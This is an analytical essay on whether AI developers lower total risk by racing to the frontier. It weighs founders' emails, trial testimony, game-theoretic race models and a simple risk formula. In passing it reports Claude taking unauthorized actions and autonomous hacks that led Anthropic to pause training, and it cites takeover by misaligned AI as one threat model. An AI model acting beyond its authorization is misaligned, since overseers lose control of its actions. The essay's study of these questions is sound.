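# Racing ahead in order to be safe: the case against the argument, the replies, and the evidence

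## The argument for leading in order to be safe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many people at these companies believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used a powerful model to build a biological weapon or if the developer lost control of the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international framework that could slow development. Their employers continue to build the technology. One defence of doing so is the leading-to-be-safe argument, which holds that a careful developer lowers the total risk by being at or near the frontier.

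*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its models, contains the shortest statement of the argument. Anthropic describes its position as "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

Critics say the argument is self-serving, meaning that people accept it because it suits their interests. They also say it is self-defeating, because when many developers act on it, they bring about the danger that each of them hoped to prevent. The strategy has a poor reputation even among people who worry about AI risk. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four ways to reduce the danger, but concedes that its audience often assumes such projects do more harm than good.

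### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would otherwise hold its place.
4. Being in front lets the company act on that care.
5. The company will in fact act on it when the time comes.

In support of premise 1, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that adding computation makes AI systems more capable in a fairly predictable way. Training the largest systems then still cost far less than a scientific project like the Hubble Space Telescope, so many companies could use the same method. But even if AI would arrive regardless of what one company does, that company can still bring the date forward by a year or two, leaving that much less time for safety research.

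The pace is also partly a matter of choice. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks they expect, pointed out in *Time* in 2023 that developers can talk to one another, make commitments, watch whether others keep them and lobby for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a halt is infeasible and undesirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes a law with speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, so he too seems to think people can set the pace.

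On premise 2, Amodei denies that the odds of AI development going badly are fixed. Whether criminals can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer installs. Whether people keep control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what goes on inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. This is plausible if making AI safe is moderately difficult. Anthropic's *Core views* also considers the two extremes. If safety is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and if it is an essentially unsolvable problem, nobody should develop very advanced AI at all. In either case, it matters much less which company leads.

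Premise 3 compares the company with whoever would otherwise hold its place, which might be another careful company rather than the most reckless rival. Nearly every company claims to be careful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind, which advertises "a holistic approach to responsibility and safety", and OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern about a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These companies can't all be the most careful, but each could be more careful than some company outside the group, which makes the premise hard to disprove from inside any one of them.

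### Having a lead and spending it

Premises 4 and 5 depend on the idea of a lead, which is the time a developer's nearest rival would need to match the developer's best model. A developer spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work or delay, which lets rivals get closer. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a case in which the leading company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

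*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* gives a more detailed plan of this kind, which assumes that a responsible company leads by one to twelve months. The company keeps scaling until its models could automate both AI research and safety research. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to take over that work. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because the AI systems will also need time to proceed safely. The planners write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of their own plan, and they expect real companies to do something less reasonable.

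Safety work slows a developer down because it competes with everything else for the same inputs, the scarcest of which is computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of competing developers in which a company divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the company puts 50 percent into capability and 5 percent into safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the capability share lengthens this to about 22 months. These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates for any real company, but a delay of about four months would use up a lead at the lower end of Greenblatt's range.

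Staff are scarce too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that during 2026 Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy while product teams paused new features. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quoted the company as saying that the effort took precedence over other work "(including research) where necessary". In August OpenAI similarly disclosed that a significant number of computing jobs connected with Astra, its most advanced model, had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

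Such burdens are usually called the "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines as demands on computation and time that slow development. Some safety research avoids this tax because companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, which also makes the model more valuable to customers. The loss of calendar time is harder to avoid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development gives researchers less time with systems at each level of capability, so they reach the next level knowing less about safety than they otherwise would.

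That leaves premise 5, which is a company's prediction about its own conduct, made years in advance, at a moment when the pressure will be worse. The fear that justified taking the lead, that a reckless rival is close behind, is just as good a reason never to give up any of that lead for safety. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* formalizes this worry. Two competing developers each have a private warning system and must decide whether to start a costly safety project. Because they fear losing their place, they set their risk thresholds for acting too high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action.

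### Three things people mean by leading

The simplest version of the argument is that a careful company must reach some decisive capability before a reckless one does. This works only if the first company to get there gains an advantage that nobody can overcome, and the careful company is first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether a winner could turn a technological lead into such an advantage, and warns that worry about this could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Grace made a more fundamental objection in Time, that the winner may be advanced AI itself, in which case hurrying is the losing move. She later argued on the AI Impacts blog that the fact that developers are racing doesn't refute her, since champions can compete fiercely at chess even at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

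A second version of the argument holds that a company should stay near the front so that it can do relevant safety research and have a say in policy. This version doesn't depend on the race having an end, and third place could be enough. Anthropic argued in *Core views* that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small ones cannot develop them. Revenue and standing also give a company more influence over regulation and industry norms. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

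Others want to lead in the hope that rivals will copy their good practices, which Anthropic calls the "race to the top". Amodei says this works better when a company is ahead, but still works to some extent when it is behind. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He explicitly denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A few paragraphs later, however, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is the finish-line argument applied to countries instead of companies.

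Disputes about leading often go astray because a critic attacks the claim that a careful developer should reach powerful AI first, and a defender replies that safety research needs frontier models. Evidence against one version of the argument may not count against another. If rivals had ignored every safety practice Anthropic introduced, the hope that rivals will copy a leader would fail, but the case for research at the frontier would be unaffected. If researchers could do all the important safety work on models a year behind the best, the research case would fail, but rivals might still copy a leader's practices.

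### Two charges

Critics who call the argument self-serving are making a claim about why people believe it. Andy Matuschak makes this complaint in *Anthropic*, his reading notes on *Core views*. He found no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom he thinks face enormous pressure to accelerate. Grace wrote in *Time* that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune.

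None of this makes the argument false. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may be right that the patient needs one, but the fee is a reason to get a second opinion. Likewise, a developer's judgment that it is careful should count for less than the same judgment from somebody with nothing to gain.

The charge that the argument is self-defeating concerns what happens when many people act on it, whatever their motives. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) made the general idea precise by defining a moral theory as self-defeating when people who successfully follow it achieve its aims less well than they otherwise would. His cases involve people with different aims, such as parents who each put their own children first. By definition, a theory that gives everybody the same aim cannot defeat itself in this way.

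That looks like good news for developers who all want a safe outcome. If they race anyway, something other than the theory has gone wrong. Their aims may differ, since each company also wants to survive and win customers, and each, as Gan stresses, bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. Or they may share the aim but disagree about who is careful. The second explanation is more interesting because it doesn't require greed. Axios described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. That doesn't quite describe a developer that cared only about safety, which would gladly slow down if the others did but can't be sure that they will.

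Suppose five companies have equally good engineers and equally sincere concern about safety. Each needs twelve months to build its next big model and, without competition, would spend another twelve on safety work, finishing in month 24. Each company can watch its own safety team but sees little of its rivals beyond their products, and it guesses that they will do three months of safety work and finish in month 15. So each raises more money, buys more chips and cuts its building time to eight months. It can then do six months of safety work and finish in month 14, a month before it expects its rivals to finish and with twice the safety work it expects from them.

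Each company has accepted all five premises in good faith, and no reckless rival existed. The result is five models in month 14, each with half the safety work its company wanted. Worse, each company now sees that its four competitors were even faster than it had feared, concludes that powerful AI was coming regardless, and plans to move faster next time.

Two of the premises failed. Each company was wrong to think itself more careful than the others. "Somebody will build it anyway" was true for each company alone but false for the five together, because each helped make the outcome certain for the rest. Grace, writing in *Time*, pictured a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

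The argument can be self-defeating without being self-serving, since the months would be the same even if the five founders worked without pay. The reverse is also possible, since a founder who mainly wants to be rich could enter a field of four truly reckless companies, tell himself that he is doing it for safety, and lower the risk.

One company in the example can't fix the problem by slowing down alone, because the other four would still finish in month 14. In Gan's model, too, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Better information would help, because a company that could look inside its rivals' offices would see that the guess of three months was wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a similar measure, giving outside evaluators employee-like access at every frontier developer. The example also leaves out copying. If the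 other four adopted one company's safety methods, that could make up for some or all of the speed that company added.

### What the evidence could show

Founders' documents can show which version of the argument the founders had in mind and whom they hoped to outrun, but not whether they judged their rivals fairly. Arithmetic can show how much safer a newcomer has to be to make up for the speed it adds to the race. Game theory can show when sincere developers would race, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Experiments can test whether people in a race overestimate how careful their own side is, but the subjects are seldom executives with billions at stake. Historians can check whether the feared rival in past arms races was really close.

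The conduct of AI companies bears most directly on premises 4 and 5, because it is a matter of record whether a company with a lead ever used it for safety. It is also the best evidence on whether rivals copied the leader or merely sped up, though nobody can observe how the same years would have gone without that company. Employees know more about the companies' motives than anyone outside, but many of them have a financial stake in the answer.

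## What founders said when they started each new developer

Critics say that every developer believes it is the responsible one. What founders have said in announcements, interviews, private emails and court testimony mostly supports this in the cases where the founders worried about AI. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence grew out of quarrels inside OpenAI, and xAI's founder distrusted both OpenAI and Microsoft. DeepMind, the oldest of these companies, fits this pattern less well, and Meta hardly fits it at all.

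Some founders feared that an existing developer was careless. Others feared that it would become too powerful if it succeeded, so they saw a second developer as a remedy even if it was no more careful than the first.

### Someone other than Google

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Hardly any other company was trying to do this then, so they had few rivals to distrust. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, other founders wrote about DeepMind in their emails as the company to beat. Tom's Hardware says DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons OpenAI was founded.

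In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the finish-line version of the leading-to-be-safe argument, though Altman gave no reason for distrusting Google. The private email became public only through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes it.

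A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He was also working on a public letter calling for regulation, but thought it best to release it once the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to an email OpenAI has since published.

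Musk was as worried about Google gaining power as about it being careless. He has said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough and called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. Musk also wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Transformer reports. By July 2017 he was worried about China too, and told colleagues that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed.

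None of this appeared in the drafts of OpenAI's public announcement that Musk and Altman exchanged in December 2015. The drafts named no rival, and promised a nonprofit with no obligation to make money, which would spread AI as widely as possible so that power over it didn't become too concentrated. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people.

The promise of openness was also weaker in private. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that telling everyone how to build advanced AI could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that, for now, sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment, and Musk answered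 "Yup".

Another of Musk's emails from that winter shows how a race can start among people who don't want one. He wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. DeepMind did not build AGI in that time, but a one-in-ten forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. Overestimating competitors is sensible for an ordinary business, but among AI developers it leads to the same mistake that started the race between the five well-meaning companies in the earlier example.

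### The founders turn the argument on each other

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to pay for more computing power. Musk proposed a structure in which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected in an email. They wrote that the point of OpenAI was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

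They also had doubts about Altman. They didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions, and said this was why they hadn't pressed harder on control.

This is better evidence for the self-serving charge than anything an outside critic could write. In a private message that did them no credit, two founders described money affecting their judgment on the question they considered most important. But they also caught the mistake and admitted it, so the same email could support the view that sincere people can notice such pressures and resist them, at least for a while.

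Musk called the email "the final straw" and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018. That year, OpenAI published its Charter, in which it promised to stop competing under certain conditions.

### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. Most of the emails above came out that year, some in court filings and some on OpenAI's website. The trial in April and May 2026 added sworn testimony and a few exhibits.

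In one exhibit, from October 2015, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releases, with himself and Musk as its first two members. The founders had thus considered a specific check on themselves before the company existed, but the people running the project would also have controlled that check.

Musk testified that he would have created a nonprofit, open-source foundation "with or without" Altman and Brockman (Robertson, 2026, *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own*). If so, Altman could not have prevented a new competitor to Google by staying out. This supports Altman's premise that somebody would do it anyway, although that person was Musk, the man he was writing to. Musk also had a reason to say this, since his case depended on the idea that OpenAI was his project and that others had taken it from him.

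*Here we are in 2026 and AI is scary smart* (2026), an entry in a live blog of the trial, quotes his testimony to the jury, in which he blamed the current acceleration on the lack of any agreement to limit AI. He also recalled having many dinners about AI safety in 2015, some of them with Altman. The emails show that the two men then planned a company.

No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding promises or whether its founders were right about Google. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, that the judge dismissed the case on that ground, and that Musk intends to appeal. The judge had also excluded the risk of human extinction from the trial.

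### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* attributes the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. Elon Musk says they left because they didn't trust Sam Altman, but he wasn't at OpenAI then, and he said it two months after losing his lawsuit against the company.

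In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that he began working on AI's risks as early as 2016 and that their difficulty made him ask whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that a company could develop safety methods, publish them, choose a careful pace and argue for sensible laws, and that total risk would then be lower than if the company had never existed. He doesn't name a company he distrusted.

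That claim is more ambitious than Altman's, which required only that OpenAI be a better owner of the technology than Google. To make the world safer than it would have been without Anthropic, the company must also make up for any speed it adds to the race. Amodei states the right test, but he does so publicly more than five years after the founding, as head of a company that has done very well since.

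His earlier record makes it harder to say which version of the argument he held. Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that in 2019 he wanted the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it could get ahead and then use the time. That is close to the rush he now says he doesn't mean by a "race to the top." He may have changed his mind, or thought the plan made sense only at OpenAI.

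### xAI, and Musk's second thoughts

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, a few months after signing an open letter that called for a slowdown. He had already invested early in DeepMind and served on OpenAI's board (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). xAI's official purpose was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

Musk's other reasons were more familiar. Fortune (2023) reported that he considered AGI inevitable, disliked the prospect of one company monopolizing AI, and didn't want to be a spectator, because spectators don't decide the outcome. Less than eight years after OpenAI was founded, he also thought it needed a counterweight. In a tweet that February, quoted in Fortune (2023), he said that OpenAI had begun as a counterweight to Google but was now a closed, profit-seeking company "effectively controlled by Microsoft".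 Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both disputed this.

xAI planned to set itself apart by making an AI that was as truth-seeking and curious as possible, which Musk still describes as the most important thing for safety. This is a theory about what kind of AI would treat people well, and it doesn't require the company to go slowly or hold anything back. Musk admitted at the trial that xAI had "partly" used distillation (training a model on another model's output) on OpenAI's systems. A careful developer's work may therefore help entrants that it trusts even less.

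At the launch of a new model in 2025, he gave a reason unrelated to responsibility. Fortune (2025) reported that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

A year later, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said that he had created OpenAI to offset Google's near-monopoly, and that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI and was now the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, which "wasn't really my intention". He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so people could either be sad about it or join in.

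Musk said that founding OpenAI had sped up AI, but he justified his current work by saying that the same acceleration would happen whatever he did. These two ideas don't fit together very well. If the pace did depend on what he did, he had a good reason to hesitate before founding xAI, and if it didn't, founding OpenAI made no difference and he has nothing to regret. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies sell AI and robots.

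Still, Musk's remark deserves some weight as an admission, because founders seldom say in public that their attempt to prevent a danger made it worse, and he gains little by saying so. But it is very weak evidence of how much OpenAI sped up the field, because he knows no better than anyone else what Google would have done without a competitor.

### Safe Superintelligence and the later breakaways

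Sutskever, who had warned Musk about dictatorship in 2017, helped lead the attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in November 2023. Altman was back within a week. Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the following month. The company has raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios. In its announcement, Sutskever promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, free from short-term commercial pressure. He named no rival but probably had OpenAI in mind. Although he blamed commerce for the trouble there, his new company still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

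Other well-known researchers and executives have since left large developers, most without giving safety as the reason. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun clashed with Meta's leadership over research direction and left to work on models that can reason about the physical world. Axios says many of these start-ups focus on something their founders consider neglected, and safety is only one example.

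People who start companies nearly always think that the existing ones are doing it wrong and that they could do better. When a founder worried about AI risk thinks so, some of that confidence may come from being the sort of person who founds companies, which weakens the safety founders' testimony a little.

### Founders who didn't claim to be the careful one

Mark Zuckerberg is the clearest exception. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought an AI disaster far less likely than one caused by disease or violence. Because he saw so little danger, he had no need to argue that his company was the safest one to face it. In a public letter in 2024, he gave a business reason for releasing Meta's models openly: Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed technology. He also argued that openness would stop a few companies from holding all the power, which is close to what OpenAI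 promised in 2015.

Some founders have denied wanting to win. In November 2015, Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. Five months earlier, Altman had described the mission as creating the first general AI. When The Economist's interviewer suggested to Musk in 2026 that the heads of the leading AI companies all want to be first, he answered, "Yes, yes".

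### How far to believe the founders

The private emails are more believable than the announcements, because the writers didn't expect the public to read them. But when Altman wrote to Musk about Google, he was seeking help from a rich man whose views on Google he already knew. He may have believed what he wrote, but he had a reason to write it either way. Musk's testimony under oath has a similar weakness, because he was trying to win a lawsuit.

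The founders do repeat one another, but their five judgments aren't independent. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI, while the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came from OpenAI. Much of the record comes from one group of acquaintances who fell out with one another. It also omits people who considered starting a careful AI company but decided it would do more harm than good, because they had no company to announce. The unilateralist's curse describes this kind of selection.

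The founders' claims also don't contradict each other, because each founder compared the new company with an older one. But OpenAI didn't replace Google, and Anthropic didn't replace OpenAI. Each new company added a developer to the race, and being more careful than the last one was not enough to make the race safer.

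## When a careful new entrant lowers the total risk

A short formula shows how much safer than its rivals a new company must be, or how much it must improve their behaviour, to make up for the speed it adds. The formula is only a teaching device. It doesn't come from a published model, and nobody has measured its quantities.

- **w** is the entrant's chance of winning, meaning that its system is the one that decides how powerful AI turns out.
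- **d** is how much less risk of catastrophe its win carries than a win by whoever would otherwise have won.
- **g** is the risk removed because rivals copy its practices.
- **a** is the risk added because the entrant speeds up the field.

The last three are in percentage points. Call the risk without the entrant R. If the entrant joins and wins, the risk is R − d, and if it joins and loses, the risk is still R. Weighting these by their chances gives w × (R − d) + (1 − w) × R, which simplifies to R − w × d. Copying then takes off g and speed adds a, whoever wins, so the risk with the entrant is R − w × d − g + a. That is less than R exactly when

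w × d + g > a.

The formula no longer contains R, so a founder can use it without knowing how dangerous AI is overall. But R still limits d. If the total risk is 7 percent, no company can be 10 points safer than another.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a founder gives her company a 25 percent chance of winning. She thinks its win would be 10 percentage points safer than a rival's, expects rivals to copy nothing, and estimates that speeding up the field adds 1 point of risk. A 25 percent chance of a 10-point reduction lowers the risk by 2.5 points, and the added speed raises it by 1, so she expects the risk to fall to 18.5 percent. With her other estimates unchanged, she would break even if her company's win were 4 points safer. If it is really only 3 points safer, she has raised the risk by a quarter of a point while believing that she lowered it.

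If four companies make the same calculation and enter, but all the companies, new and existing, are in fact equally careful, then d is zero for each entrant. Each adds one percentage point of risk by increasing speed, and the total rises to 24 percent. The total would be somewhat lower if their effects on speed overlapped, but the entrants would still bring no extra care to offset the increase.

Copying can reverse this. If each of the four companies also invents a safety practice that the others adopt, and each practice removes 1.5 points of risk, then each company lowers the risk by a net half a point and the total falls to 18 percent. The total would fall as long as each practice removed more than 1 point, even if none of the four were safer than the rest.

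These quantities aren't independent. Rivals that adopt everything a careful company does become as careful as it is, so a founder who claims the full value of both d and g is partly counting the same care twice. A company can also raise w by skimping on safety, but that lowers d.

### Whether winning helps

People who defend racing usually have an arms race in mind, in which the worst outcome is to come second. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adapts the payoffs of an arms race to AI. Two players each decide whether to build. In the ordinary arms race, building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In what Grace calls the suicide race, if either player builds, both lose everything. In her third game, building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race. One player's expected results are as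 follows.

| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 percent chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

With these payoffs, the game is an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and building is the best choice regardless of what the rival does. Above 90 percent it is a suicide race, and building is always the wrong choice. Between those thresholds is the third game, in which the best choice is to build if the rival builds and refrain if the rival refrains.

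Grace made the numbers up, and she points out that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction counts as a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of destruction reaches about 0.9 percent. But joining a rival who is already building is still worthwhile up to 90 percent, because the player who stays out faces the same destruction anyway.

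That last result depends on the assumption in Grace's game that a second builder adds no danger to what the first has created, which makes a zero in the formula. With the loss still at 1,000 units and the first builder's danger at 50 percent, a second builder does better to stay out if joining would add more than 0.4 percentage points to the danger. So even someone who thinks only of her own side, and is sure that the rival will build, can justify joining only if a is small.

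Grace's broader point is that d is small if a safety-minded team doesn't know how to make its AI safe enough, because its victory then carries nearly the same risk as anyone else's. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a harsher version of this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that any team using modern methods could build a superintelligence without a catastrophe, which would make d roughly zero for everyone. They think observers judge Anthropic too favorably because they compare it with other AI companies, and that even the more cautious companies are reckless. They also note that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and is still one of the largest carmakers. If cutting corners helps a company compete, a careful entrant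 also has a lower w.

Even someone less pessimistic can doubt that d is large. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned systems, misuse of obedient ones, a preventive war between states, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical alignment work directly addresses only the first. Any of the five could also happen long after somebody has built the first powerful system safely. A careful winner might therefore do everything right and still not prevent a war, or a disaster with a competitor's model a year later.

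### Safety work without a victory

Grace reports, from conversations with friends, how defenders of racing answer the games in the table. They say even a small chance of surviving is worth fighting over if the other side would use its victory badly, by permanently fixing some foolish version of its values in place. Grace doubts that foreign values are much worse, since any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of a good future. But she also built a spreadsheet model in which she grants much of what her friends say.

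In the model each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and the side that puts more into capabilities is likelier to finish first. One side's safety work also helps the other, at a discount. Grace chose a case that sounds like a clear reason to race:

- Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 percent chance of fixing something mediocre in place.
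- The rival puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- The rival is likelier to misuse a victory. Even with aligned AI, it has a 5 percent chance of a fairly bad result where the careful side would reliably get the best one.
- Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts the careful side's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero.
- The rival gets half the benefit of the careful side's safety work.

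The careful side still does best by putting everything into safety and losing. If it races, neither side does any safety work, and the chance of doom from the winner's AI is 7 percent whoever wins. If it gives up the race, the rival wins with half of full safety. If that removes half the danger, the chance of doom falls to 3.5 percent, which is worth more than keeping a slightly foolish rival from winning. In the formula, the careful side gives up all of w × d, and its whole benefit comes from g.

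The usual argument for entry compares a world with the careful company to a world without it. Grace's example adds a third option, an organization that does safety work and gives the results away without trying to win. It could supply some g while adding very little a. That would be better than no new organization at all, so a founder ought to have to show that the company would do better still. Founders can reply that the most useful safety research needs frontier models and that rivals ignore outsiders. Either point, if true, would lower the 50 percent in Grace's example. Grace says her model probably isn't very good. She takes from it that the best speed depends on many plausible inputs, and that people's intuitions about when to race are poor.

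Grace made a similar list in *Time* about five months later. On her list, whether to hurry depends, among other things, on how much one party's safety work protects everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. These factors correspond fairly well to g, d and part of a.

In her most recent version, *ai as a trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace describes rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates. Each fears that its enemies will get the treasure first, though the horses may be full of enemy soldiers. She asks whether knowing that other cities are doing it is enough reason to do the same. The comparison makes the case for restraint look stronger than it is, because a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, while a company that declines to build AI is still exposed to what its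 competitors build. That exposure is why the entry argument tempts people who agree with Grace about the danger.

### How rivals respond

A founder will underestimate *a* if she counts only how much her own engineers will advance the field, because rivals react. This reaction is central to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case, which is mainly about whether the United States should race China.

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A revised version lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner's advantage may not last if rivals steal its models, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage its data centres. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds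 back, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

So the answer depends on what the rival will do, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that this isn't fixed. A state that races persuades its opponent that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is hopeless, so expecting a race can cause one. The two authors take no stand on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic. In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved freely between companies and countries.

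That objection is less persuasive for companies. Somebody founding a frontier developer in 2026 would join rivals that are already going about as fast as they can, which is close to the case that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open. The objection is much stronger against the early entrants. When Musk and Altman planned OpenAI in 2015, they had one serious competitor, and its pace may well have depended on whether anyone challenged it. Formal models of racing developers can show when such reactions reinforce each other, but how much each entrant sped up the field is a separate, historical question.

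### "Others will do so nearly as fast"

The usual defence of a small a is that the technology is coming anyway. Amodei makes a strong version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor. He writes that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

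Grace disputes the general idea that people build whatever is valuable. Fear or ethics has held back human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. These are good examples against inevitability in general, but they are weaker evidence about AI in 2026, when Amodei can point to trillions of dollars a year in prospective revenue. Law and stigma were also the main restraints on cloning, so that example is better evidence for collective restraint than for the idea that one company's absence would matter.

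How small is a? According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one company disappeared overnight, another would soon reach the same point. But the others may be close behind because they have been chasing it, so this doesn't settle how fast they would have moved if it had never existed.

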